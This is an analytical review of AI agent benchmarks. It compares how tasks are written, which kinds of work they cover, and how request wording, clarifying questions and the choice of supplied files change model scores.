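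One successful example started from an office task in which the agent had to find an urgent email and post a summary of it. The target had solved this task in all six attempts. Kimi K3, the author, replaced it with a handover between two engineers. The agent has to read a series of alerts and list only the critical incidents that are still open, so it must notice that a later email has closed some of them. The target solved this version in two of six attempts.

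The unsuccessful authors made several kinds of mistake. Some added a subtle condition to make a task harder, then spelled it out in the instructions to be fair, which made the task easy again. Others added steps and tightened tolerances instead of requiring better judgement. Some tested a draft on the target, revised the draft in response and delivered the new version without testing it again.

More time seems to help. Kimi K3's overall score, which also reflects the quality of the tasks, rose from 18.4 to 54.1 out of 100 when it had three hours per task instead of 45 minutes. With the longer limit it also used a higher reasoning setting, which may explain part of the increase.

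It's hard to say whether people are any better at writing tasks of the intended difficulty. On 31 of AcademiClaw's 80 tasks (39%), between one and four of the six models passed. That is higher than 25%, but reviewers had already rejected 150 submissions, and results from six different models are more likely to be mixed than results from six attempts by the same model.

*AutoDataBench*'s method would also work for comparing groups of human authors. Students, professionals and benchmark developers could each write new versions of the same 24 tasks, without access to the target model. Reviewers would need to identify the broken tasks, because otherwise a group that made more mistakes could appear to write harder tasks.

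## Academic work, assistant work and paid work: what each set of tasks covers

People usually write benchmark tasks about work they know, even when the benchmark is meant to cover something broader. Eight researchers spent two weeks building the 60 tasks in WildClawBench, which tests agents that act on a user's behalf, and some of the tasks probably reflect the researchers' own work. InternLM describes one in which the agent compiles a daily digest of more than 50 research papers. In others, the agent extracts tables from papers, traces who has worked with whom in academia, or turns a paper into a poster.

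### Three kinds of work

Assistant work is what people might hand to a personal assistant, such as email, calendars, shopping and travel. In one ShellBench task, the agent writes a short note planning a day that includes a work call. The plan has to cover a child's school pickup between 3:45 and 4:10 pm.

Academic work includes proofs, coursework, model training and research reports. One AcademiClaw task consists of the five problems from the 2025 International Linguistics Olympiad. The agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar languages from a few translated examples.

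Paid professional work is what an employer or client pays for, such as the price-to-earnings calculation in APEX-Agents.

These categories depend on who wants the work done, so they overlap. A literature review is coursework for a student and paid work for a research assistant. AcademiClaw also contains tasks that would fit an assistant benchmark, such as planning a trip to Hangzhou.

### Did earlier OpenClaw benchmarks test only assistant work?

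Lu and colleagues write that earlier benchmarks for OpenClaw tested "exclusively" assistant-level tasks, and they present AcademiClaw as the first academic-level one. The table gives their comparison.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source | Level | Domain knowledge | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench | 23 | Community | Assistant | Low | No |
| Claw-Eval | 300 | Researchers | Assistant | Medium | No |
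| ClawBench | 153 | Researchers | Assistant | Low | No |
| WildClawBench | 60 | Researchers | Assistant | Medium | No |
| LiveClawBench | 30 | Researchers | Assistant | Medium | No |
| AcademiClaw | 80 | Students | Academic | High | 16 tasks |

They use "assistant-level" to mean work that needs neither deep expertise nor sustained reasoning over many steps. For some of the five benchmarks, their own descriptions support the label.

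The term "assistant work" fits *ClawBench* (2026), whose tasks span 15 categories of everyday life on 144 live websites, and *LiveClawBench* (2026), which has "real-world assistant tasks" in its subtitle. It mostly fits PinchBench, although its makers call it a test of "coding agents" and its tasks include writing code and researching topics as well as scheduling meetings.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits less well. It has 161 general tasks, many of which use services such as email and inventory systems; 101 tasks with video, documents or visual code; and 38 professional consultations on subjects such as labour law, clinical pharmacy, seismic design and fire codes. In the consultations, a separate model plays the client and reveals key facts only if the agent asks for them. In a mortgage task, for example, the client is about five years into a 30-year loan and wants to pay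 some of it off early. Before answering, the agent has to find out the outstanding principal, the interest rate, the repayment scheme and the number of instalments already paid. Ye and colleagues aimed for the difficulty of routine work for a competent professional, which is easier than an olympiad but harder than managing a calendar.

WildClawBench is the clearest counterexample. Twelve of its tasks are about code. In one of these, the agent must write a program that runs SAM3, an image-segmentation model, with only the model's source code as a guide, and in another it must reproduce benchmark results. These tasks are more like AcademiClaw's machine-learning tasks than like sorting email. Koc and colleagues also class WildClawBench as only partly everyday.

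A weaker version of Lu and colleagues' claim would be easier to defend. The five earlier benchmarks contained a lot of assistant work and some professional and research tasks, and apparently none needed a graphics processor. The five also aren't independent samples of what developers think users need, because Ye and colleagues took 14 of PinchBench's 23 tasks.

### From ten million requests to 100 tasks

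Koc and colleagues based ShellBench on 10,456,576 requests that people had made to assistants and agreed to share for research. A language model converted each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm grouped similar requests. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, then read 100 requests from each of the 250 largest groups, judged whether they belonged together, and wrote a short scenario for each of the 233 groups that passed.

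Independent developers turned these scenarios into tasks. Each first built a workspace of realistic files and applications. An automated system checked the workspace for realism, and two people decided whether to accept it. The developer then wrote the rest of the task. A second automated review used trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to assess the task's difficulty and fairness. Finally, two senior reviewers judged the task independently, and both had to accept it. A task that failed these checks more than three times was permanently rejected, which discouraged developers from resubmitting tasks until one passed.

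This produced 100 tasks, with a median request length of 43 words. A model grades 90 of the tasks, which have a median of 188 files each. More than half of the 721 grading criteria for those 90 tasks concern safety, such as not revealing private information in a reply.

Between 7 November and 2 December 2026, Koc and colleagues tested 19 models in five harnesses, covering 94 of the 95 possible pairings. Each pairing attempted every task three times at each of three effort settings, for 84,600 attempts in total. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate, at 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 61.4%. GPT-6 Luna had the lowest, at 18.8%. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 66.4%.

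Agents were often inconsistent. They passed 42.9% of all attempts, but when attempts were grouped in threes, they passed all three in only 26.5% of groups. The model usually mattered much more than the harness. Within one harness, the best and worst models were typically 47.9 points apart, compared with 8.3 points for one model's best and worst harnesses. Among the five best models, though, the harness made slightly more difference than the model.

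Agents also failed at least one safety criterion in 11.2% of the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion.

Users determined only the types of errand, and the team dropped less common types by keeping only the 250 largest groups. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the scenarios, took part in the trial runs and judged the results, which could have biased its own score in either direction.

### Is assistant work easier?

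Some assistant benchmarks are easy for strong models. *PinchBench · Kilo Code 出品的 OpenClaw Agent Benchmark*, a page of third-party notes, reports PinchBench scores of 86% to 92% for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all three attempts on 70.4% of Claw-Eval's service and consultation tasks, but only 55.0% of AcademiClaw's tasks in a single attempt. Both benchmarks set the pass mark at 75 out of 100.

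WildClawBench points the other way. InternLM tested five of AcademiClaw's six models, also in OpenClaw, and both teams report average scores with partial credit.

| Model | AcademiClaw | WildClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.9 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.6 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.7 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.3 | 40.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 63.1 | 33.8 |

Every model scores between 15 and 30 points lower on the supposedly assistant-level benchmark than on AcademiClaw. The ranking is nearly the same on both. Only Qwen and Gemini, which are almost tied on AcademiClaw, swap places.

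Some of the gap comes from the benchmarks' rules. WildClawBench allows at most 20 minutes per task and AcademiClaw allows 60. InternLM also dropped any task on which the models in its pilot all scored within 20 points of each other, because such tasks are often too easy or too hard to separate models. Applying that rule to AcademiClaw's published scores would keep 40 of its 80 tasks and lower the six models' average from about 66 to about 62, so the filter probably explains only a small part of the gap. Stricter marking could explain much more, but there is no good way to tell from the published averages.

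ShellBench suggests why errands can be difficult even when they require no specialist knowledge. In 76% of attempts at the school-pickup task, the agent's plan failed the criterion about the pickup. On a task about freight charges, 40% of attempts failed a criterion that forbids recommending a duplicate payment, an incorrect total, or the release of charges from the wrong month. Any educated adult could understand these requirements, but the agent has to notice the relevant facts among many files and use all of them. Because attempts are graded against a rubric, an agent can fail the pickup criterion just by not mentioning the pickup.

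The assistant tasks that benchmark authors have written are therefore not reliably easier than academic ones, because a few dozen messy files and strict grading can make a simple request harder than a homework exercise.

### Why similar scores can mean different things

The best average on ShellBench is 62.5%, and the best score in InternLM's paper on WildClawBench is 62.2%, by Claude Opus 4.7. The two scores are not directly comparable, because ShellBench's is the share of attempts that met every criterion, while WildClawBench's includes partial credit. The ShellBench leader is also a much newer model. Claude Opus 4.7 would probably score well below 62% on ShellBench.

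*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 77 tasks from everyday life and work, including shopping, travel, research and business, which agents do on the live web. At least three people agreed on the success criteria for each task. A run passes if the agent's overall score is at least 85% and no part of its work scores below 3 out of 5. Across 23 combinations of model, harness and effort setting, 32.3% of runs passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the highest pass rate, at 54.5%.

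In one EverydayBench task, a user wants a quick market check before buying a cabin to rent out near Asheville, North Carolina. The agent should also find out whether local rules allow short-term rentals of whole homes, because the plan fails if they don't. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property had to be eligible but did not check the rules.

The date of marking affects EverydayBench scores, because the judge checks claims against current web pages. When Huang and colleagues marked the same answers again after 30 days, the average score fell from 69.0% to 61.4%. Prices and availability had changed in the meantime.

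Comparing models is more useful than comparing raw scores. Five models ran on both ShellBench and EverydayBench in the same harness, at a setting labelled "high".

| Model and harness | ShellBench | EverydayBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 66.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 64.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 50.7% | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Code | 49.7% | 48.1% |
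| GPT-6 Luna, Codex | 24.0% | 29.9% |

GPT-6.1 Sol leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 14 points on ShellBench and trails it by 5 on EverydayBench. This 19-point swing has a standard error of at most 11 points, and probably nearer 8 because models tend to fail the same tasks. It is fairly good evidence that the gap between the models depends on the benchmark, though the live web, the judges or the marking rules could be the cause. Both benchmarks cover mostly everyday work, so knowing that a benchmark tests "assistant tasks" is not enough to choose between these models.

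### Subject against model in AcademiClaw

Lu and colleagues divided their tasks into six categories and found large differences in average score.

| Category | Tasks | Average of six models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and creativity | 7 | 76.9 | GPT-5.4 (83.7) |
| Machine learning and AI engineering | 17 | 69.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (74.1) |
| Software engineering | 17 | 69.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 (75.0) |
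| Research and analysis | 21 | 68.2 | GPT-5.4 (71.6) |
| Applied and domain-specific | 7 | 60.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 (70.9) |
| STEM reasoning | 11 | 50.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 (61.5) |

The categories differ by up to 26.3 points, while the models' overall averages differ by only 8.8. Lu and colleagues conclude that what a task tests matters more than which model attempts it.

One problem is that AcademiClaw compared six strong models from about the same time. The average scores of ShellBench's 19 models span almost 44 points, and tests of a single harness often span as much. Adding a few weaker models to AcademiClaw could easily have reversed the conclusion without changing any task.

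The categories are also small. The two largest differences involve language, which has seven tasks, and STEM reasoning, which has 11. The three biggest categories contain 55 of the 80 tasks, and their averages are within 1.3 points of each other. AcademiClaw's task averages have a standard deviation of about 17 points, so randomly sorting the tasks into six groups of these sizes would typically produce a gap of about 13 points between the highest and lowest groups. The actual gap is 26.3 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone but probably overstates the effect of subject.

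A third objection is that every task has its own rubric. An answer to an olympiad problem may simply be wrong, while mediocre song lyrics can still earn marks for structure and style. The score of 50.6 for STEM reasoning could mean that models are worse at science, that these problems are harder, or that their authors marked more strictly. The difficulty of a STEM task also varies between models. On a physics competition task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2, each in a single attempt.

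The mix of subjects matters less for the ranking than for the scores. If every category had equal weight, the six models would finish in the same order by average score as they do now. A narrower benchmark could give a different order. GPT-5.4 comes first on research and analysis and last on machine learning, where its average is more than nine points below that of any other model. (One of its scores there is the suspicious zero on moving a program between machine-learning libraries, but it would still be last without that failure.)

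### What 43 benchmarks leave out

Lu and colleagues compared a few related benchmarks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the whole American labour market.

Wang and colleagues used O*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each occupation, to build a list of 23 job families, such as legal work or management, and a list of 41 skills, such as getting information or resolving conflicts. They used GPT-5 to match each task's instructions to every relevant entry in both lists. To save money, they sampled from benchmarks with many similar tasks, adding batches of five tasks until new ones contributed little. This left 10,288 tasks. They then compared the results with government figures on employment and pay.

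Their measure of coverage is

coverage = (categories with at least one matching task) / (all categories)

Together, the benchmarks cover 13 of 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of 41 skills (85.4%). Computer and mathematical work has by far the most tasks, although it accounts for only 7.6% of American employment. Other fields also involve a lot of computer work but have few tasks.

| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
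|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly, concentrating on getting information and working with computers, with little that involves dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since clear instructions and automatic checks are easier to write for some kinds of work than others. This explanation is plausible and consistent with AcademiClaw's experience, since scoring problems were the most common reason for rejecting its submissions.

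The mapping seems reasonably accurate. Wang and colleagues had two people check 90 examples, and the checkers' agreement with the model was about 90%. But a job family counts as covered if it has a single task, so coverage doesn't measure whether that task is typical or good. GPT-5 also had only the instructions, which may not include everything a task involves.

Wang and colleagues' set of benchmarks is already somewhat dated. It includes GDPval but not APEX-Agents or any of the OpenClaw family. APEX-Agents alone has 160 legal tasks, while Wang and colleagues counted roughly 58 legal examples across their whole set. A list of occupations is also an awkward standard for assistant work, because personal tasks such as choosing your own dinner aren't part of anyone's job. An assistant benchmark can leave every gap in the table unfilled and still cover what its users need.

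### Who could fill the gaps?

More tasks from computer science students like AcademiClaw's would mostly add to the field that is already covered best. Students from other faculties could help more. Engineering and architecture students do design projects with professional software, and law students have already written questions for QuestBench. Management is harder to cover this way because few undergraduates have experience managing people.

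Professionals have that experience, but recruiting them doesn't guarantee broad coverage. GDPval's 220 public tasks cover 11 of the 23 job families, the same number as GAIA, a set of general questions for AI assistants. SWE-bench covers three. GDPval covers more skills than any other benchmark in the study, but much of its breadth comes from OpenAI choosing 44 occupations before looking for authors.

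User logs show what people already ask for, which is valuable for testing an assistant, but they won't include a reorganisation that a manager doesn't trust an agent to handle. Surveys can identify some of this unmet demand, and JobBench's started from work that people want automated. *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026) instead bases its mix of workflows on public signals of demand, which other researchers can inspect. Koc and colleagues can't release their users' requests for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't check whether ShellBench's errands are representative.

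Work with other people is probably the hardest gap to fill, whoever writes the tasks. Claw-Eval simulates clients, and six WildClawBench tasks have agents coordinate with simulated colleagues by email or chat. Researchers created both and had to imagine how the other person would behave, whereas a pharmacist knows from experience which medicines patients forget to mention. Ye and colleagues report that their task authors had varied educational backgrounds, but not whether a pharmacist wrote the pharmacy consultations.

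## The wording of the request and the files supplied

Comparing published benchmarks can't show which of a task author's choices matter, because the benchmarks differ in too many ways. A few research teams have kept the job and the scoring rule fixed and changed only the request or the files supplied with it. None of them compared student authors with expert authors, but their results give the best available indication of how much the request and the files can change a score.

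### How people ask for code

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared what people type to coding agents with the problem statements in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The real requests came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share. *RealSWE* took only the first request from each session, because a SWE-bench agent also gets a single message, and kept those that asked for new code or a fix to a fault. More than half of the remaining 1,589 requests were not in the user's own words, and were mostly plans that an agent had written or text that a tool had inserted. Removing these left 718 requests to compare with 1,229 benchmark statements.

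The team divided both sets into bug fixes and feature requests, then recorded what kinds of information each text contained. The categories for bug reports were the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the fault, the computing environment, and anything else, such as links or dates. Those for feature requests were the feature, the motivation for it, and anything else. GPT-5.4 did the labelling, and people checked samples of its work.

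In 88% of the real requests, the user described only the problem or the feature, sometimes with a few extras such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark statements were this sparse. The table shows how often each other kind of information appeared. Its last column gives the average change in four models' pass rates when the team deleted that information, in an experiment described below.

| Information | Real requests | Benchmark statements | Change when deleted |
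|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% | −8.0 points |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% | −0.8 |
| Bug fixes: environment | 3.3% | 25.9% | +0.7 |
| Bug fixes: anything else | 26.9% | 47.8% | −1.8 |
| Features: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% | −3.4 |
| Features: anything else | 29.6% | 53.4% | +0.7 |

About 87% of the real requests were also casual in tone, while 94% of the benchmark statements were formal. Real requests averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for several coding benchmarks. Pasted error messages probably account for much of the length of the real requests.

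Developers wrote most of the bug reports and most of the requests to agents, so this difference comes from the situation they were writing in, not from the kind of person writing. Someone who files a bug report is writing to strangers who may ignore it if it is incomplete, whereas someone typing to an agent can add the missing details a minute later.

### The same tasks with shorter requests

Kim and colleagues rewrote existing tasks to measure the effect on scores. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of each problem statement by the kind of information they gave, without changing the words, so that the team could delete one kind and keep the rest. The model then rephrased the text as a casual instruction but left code, error messages and file names unchanged. One task for Django, a toolkit for building websites, became "Add a skip-checks option to the runserver command." The tests that decide whether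 an agent has succeeded stayed the same.

This method needs original statements that contain every kind of information. Only 302 statements did. Another 101 lacked only the computing environment, which the team filled in from the software supplied with the benchmark. After discarding 22 faulty rewrites, the team had 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests. These 381 tasks are harder than the ones left out. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of them in their original form, compared with 63.0% of the others.

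Seven models each attempted both versions of every task three times, in the same simple harness. In the realistic version, about three quarters of the requests described only the problem or the feature, and the rest also included other material.

| Model | Original | Realistic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
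| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

Every model scored lower, by 6.4 points on average. The average drop was 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. Most models also took slightly more steps and cost slightly more to run, so they seem to have searched for the missing information but did not always find it.

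The change is mostly a level shift. The drops range from 4 to 8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Chance variation between repeated runs would alone produce a standard deviation of about 1.2, which leaves only a little room for an interaction.

Kim and colleagues emphasise that the ranking changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. But it was only 1.0 point behind Qwen on the original requests and 0.5 ahead on the realistic ones, a shift of 1.5 points. They report a larger shift of 3.7 points (95% interval 0.7 to 7.3) because their statistical test counts a task as solved if at least two of the three runs succeeded. They also singled out this pair from 21, and one pair in 21 can easily look significant by chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first and MiniMax M3 last on both versions.

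None of the seven models tested was among the strongest even when the study came out. Kim and colleagues note that they did not test GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3. A stronger model might be better at inferring what a user wants, so the drop could be smaller for current agents.

### Tone and content

Rephrasing a complete statement casually, without deleting anything, had almost no effect. The four models' average didn't change on bug fixes and fell by 1.8 points on feature requests. None of the eight comparisons, one per model and task type, was statistically significant.

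The content of the request mattered much more. Deleting the desired behaviour from a bug report lowered each of the four models' scores by between 7 and 9 points. Deleting the steps to reproduce the fault or the details of the environment made little difference on average, perhaps because an agent can often work these out by running the code. Deleting the motivation from feature requests also lowered scores, but most of that effect came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost 7.1 points, while the others lost between 1.8 and 2.8.

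*StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,749 prompts for 48 programming problems from 80 students who had taken one semester of Python. These prompts distinguished between five models better than existing benchmarks did, which suggests that imperfect requests can be useful test material. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), students eventually solved 57% of their problems on average, often after several failed attempts, and one succeeded only after 32 attempts.

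*Substance Beats Style* (2024) attributes the failures of such prompts to missing information, not to the students' phrasing. The students were using a model that is now several generations old, and they were far less experienced than AcademiClaw's contributors. Still, the finding agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, which is encouraging because the two studies used very different writers and models.

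This suggests that differences in voice between students and experts matter less than differences in what they mention. If students left out the desired behaviour more often than experts, agents could score up to about 8 points lower on students' bug reports. Nobody has shown that students do leave it out more often, and experts might leave out more because what is obvious to a specialist may not seem worth writing down.

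Benchmark editing probably hides much of any such difference. AcademiClaw's reviewers rejected unclear requests, so the remaining ones are likely to be more complete than what the same students normally type to an agent.

### Does a vague request have one right answer?

A serious objection to rewriting tasks in this way is that the original tests may fail an agent that did what the user asked. Suppose a user writes that a program crashes on empty input and asks the agent to fix it. The agent could make the program return an empty result or show a clear error message. Both would stop the crash, but the original tests may accept only one.

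Some of the 8-point loss from deleting the desired behaviour could therefore come from agents choosing a reasonable alternative. SWE-bench Pro is especially prone to this problem because its tasks come with a list of requirements that specify the behaviour the tests check. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the problem statement before dividing the statement into parts, so deleting the desired behaviour can also delete the details that made the tests fair.

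Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) partly guarded against this in *LHAW*. They also removed information from existing tasks, then ran agents on each shortened version several times. When every attempt failed in the same way, a model judged whether the agents had satisfied the shortened request. For example, if a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 loses the age range, an agent that lists every user has correctly completed a different task. The team discarded 18 of the 233 shortened versions of 13 office tasks because they had become new tasks.

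That is about 8%, which is probably an underestimate. The safeguard applies only when all the attempts end in the same state. If one agent returned an empty result and another showed an error message, and the tests rejected both, Pu and colleagues' rules would classify the task as impossible to solve without the missing information.

Kim and colleagues checked that their rewrites kept the intended meaning, but they don't report whether failed solutions were reasonable responses to the shorter requests, so the 6.4-point drop is better evidence about scores than about ability. The models still solved about 86% as many tasks as before, so they must often have been able to infer the right answer from the surrounding code or ordinary convention.

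Some unstated requirements are fair to test. A competent developer asked to add an export button would not let it overwrite the user's other files, even if nobody told them to avoid it. If the author lists every such requirement, the task no longer tests whether the agent would have thought of them. One compromise would be to show the short request to several people, ask each what they would expect, and test only what they agree on.

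### Letting the agent ask

People can also clarify a vague request by asking whoever made it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of this, in which GPT-4o shortened all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Agents got either the short version alone or the short version and a simulated user, another model that had the full issue and could answer questions about it. Kim and colleagues also describe an earlier project, Saving SWE-Bench, that rewrote tasks to resemble real chats, but it changed several features at once, so its results can't be used to tell which change mattered.

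When the agents could question a simulated user, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the pass rate it had with the full issue, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. But the researchers had to tell the agents to ask. When the agents could choose, Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question, even when the instructions said that questions were critical to success. The shortened issues were also somewhat artificial, because real vague issues usually contained more code, error messages and other technical details than GPT-4o's versions did.

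Pu and colleagues found that letting agents ask questions can change which model does better. On their shortened SWE-bench Pro tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% in at least one of three attempts and GPT-5.2 solved 69%. When the agents could question a simulated user, GPT-5.2 rose to 91% and Sonnet stayed at 79%. This is probably because GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its attempts and Sonnet in 11%. A benchmark author who writes vague requests therefore also has to decide whether anyone will answer the agents' questions.

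In Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues' *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user opens with a vague request, inspects the agent's work, and reveals further requirements one at a time. The team ran each of 75 tasks from three coding benchmarks both this way and with the full instructions given at the start, using the same final tests.

| Model | Full instructions | Conversation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
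| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | −24.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | −23.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | −10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | −2.5 |

Opus leads Sonnet by 29 points with full instructions but by only 8 in conversation. This change of about 21 points has a standard error of roughly 10. The lead also shrinks by about two thirds in log-odds, so low scores alone don't explain the change. This is fairly good evidence that the switch to conversation affects the two models differently. But the conversation also tests whether an agent remembers earlier requirements and can revise its own work, so the vague opening isn't the only possible cause.

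When the team classified the causes of failed attempts, about 12% of the labels were for requirements that the simulated user had never revealed. Raghavendra and colleagues modelled this user on what *SWE-chat* calls an "expert nitpicker", the most common type of user there, who keeps a steady goal and meticulously corrects the agent. Opus's pass rate was 6.7 points lower with the nitpicker than with a neutral simulated user, and Kimi's was 1.3 points higher. With 75 tasks, differences this small could be noise.

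For newer models, the evidence is only suggestive. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, replayed 58 recorded coding sessions with five models and a simulated version of each original user. They scored each model by the goals it met and by how many messages the user had to send. GPT-6 Sol came first in the 26 sessions that opened with a detailed request and third in the 32 that opened with a brief one, while Claude Opus 5.5 came third and first, respectively. However, each model had only one attempt per session, and the two groups contain different work, so the brief requests may have involved jobs that suit Opus.

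### A company with hundreds of files

An author also decides which files the agent gets. In GDPval, for example, experts chose the files for each task, so the agent doesn't have to search through years of old drafts and other departments' records, as many real jobs require.

Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, measured the effect of this help. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company, PharmaCo, from a real company's records, which they rewrote to remove identifying details. An agent takes the role of a particular employee on a particular date and can open only the files that employee could have opened. The number of files varies by role but is in the hundreds, and in two departments it is 775.

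Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, separately turned events from the company's history into tasks. They then merged their versions into one set of eight, which includes an audit of a supplier's change and an assessment of a product's shelf life. The tasks have 72 scoring criteria in total. For each task, each expert picked the files that an agent would need, without adding, editing or summarising anything. The selections were small, with a median of nine files.

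Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted every task eight times, four times with everything the employee could see and twice with each expert's selection, for a total of 192 runs. Hua and Lian recorded the share of criteria the agents met. They also recorded evidence access, which is how often an agent had read enough of the relevant documents to meet a criterion; seeing a file's name in a list didn't count as reading it.

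| Measure | Expert-chosen files | Everything visible |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Evidence access | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria met when the agent had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

Agents met a larger share of the criteria with the experts' files, by 8.7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points, so the difference is fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain.

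### Why the extra files lowered scores

The agents did about equally well in the two conditions once they had read the right documents. The main difference was how often they got that far. The overall pass rate can be written as

pass rate = a × p₁ + (1 − a) × p₀

where a is the share of criteria for which the agent read the evidence, p₁ is its pass rate on those criteria, and p₀ is its pass rate on the others. With everything visible, the raw figures are a = 0.729, p₁ = 0.842 and p₀ = 0.232, which gives 67.7%. If a rises to 0.904, its value with the experts' files, and nothing else changes, the result is 78.4%. That is slightly more than the agents actually achieved with the experts' files, so the difference in access is large enough to account for the whole gap.

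This calculation assumes that agents would have used the documents they missed as effectively as they used the ones they found. That may be wrong, because documents that are hard to find could also be hard to interpret. But it is consistent with how the agents failed. When everything was visible, they failed 175 times without having read the evidence, compared with 63 times when they had the experts' files.

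The result was reversed in one task, "validation defense", where agents met 65.7% of the criteria with the experts' files and 78.7% with everything visible, although they found the evidence equally often. Even after reading the evidence, they did worse with the experts' files, at 78.6% against 92.9%. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts left out related records that would have helped the agents understand the evidence. This is plausible, since experts may not notice how much background they supply from memory. But the difference could also be due to chance, since this is a single task with nine criteria.

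### Which agents benefited

All three agents did better with the experts' files, and their order stayed the same.

| Agent | Everything visible | Expert-chosen files | Gain in criteria met | Gain in evidence access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% | 85.8% | 6.2 | 12.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 78.1% | 12.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 66.7% | 6.9 | 22.3 |

Opus's lead over Grok fell from 14.2 points to 7.7. Hua and Lian attribute much of Opus's original lead to being better at finding evidence, an advantage that disappears when an expert has already found it. If they are right, this interaction matters to buyers, because a company's real files haven't already been narrowed to nine by an expert.

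The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Grok did gain more access than Opus, but GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most access of all, and its score rose only about as much as Opus's. Opus's lead shrinks by nearly half when measured in percentages but by about a quarter in log-odds, so part of the change comes from the choice of scale. With only eight tasks, even the smaller drop could be partly luck. Each agent also used a different harness, so the comparison isn't purely between models.

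### Two experts, one task

The two experts chose slightly different files for five of the eight tasks. Hua and Lian report that switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed a task's pass rate by 6.6 points on average, with a range of 1.2 to 13.3 points. They note that the average change is a third of the 19.8-point gap between the best and worst agents, and take this as evidence that the choice of expert can change scores substantially.

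Much of the 6.6 points could be noise. The largest change, 13.3 points, was on the shelf-life assessment, for which both experts had chosen exactly the same files, so it must have come from chance variation between runs.

A difference of 6.6 points is about what one might see if the experts' choices had no effect. Each expert's version of a task had six runs, which produced between 30 and 84 judgments on individual criteria. As a rough estimate, if every judgment were independent and had a 77% chance of passing, two sets of runs on identical files would differ by about 6.8 points on average. The true noise could be lower, because some criteria almost always pass or fail, or higher, because criteria within a run tend to pass or fail together.

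Over all eight tasks, the two experts' selections gave similar results, 9.1 and 8.2 points above the full set of files. Comparing the 6.6 points with the 19.8-point gap between agents is therefore misleading, because the gap is an average over all the tasks, while the 6.6 points measures changes within single tasks, which largely cancel out across tasks.

Better evidence of a difference between the experts comes from before the runs began. For "authority response", the second expert had left out a document that all 14 criteria depended on. A check caught this, and the expert added the file. An omission like this can matter far more than a 6.6-point difference. Without the check, agents would have had insufficient evidence for every criterion in the task, and the benchmark would have recorded most of the resulting failures as agent failures.

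### Would students choose different files?

WorkWorlds had no student authors, so it can't compare them with experts, but it does suggest how expertise might matter. Picking nine useful files out of 775 requires knowing which records professionals rely on, and a student might leave out a necessary file or add dozens of irrelevant ones. Leaving out a necessary file can make a task impossible, while adding irrelevant files makes it harder but perhaps more realistic. An expert's choice of files could therefore also raise or lower scores.

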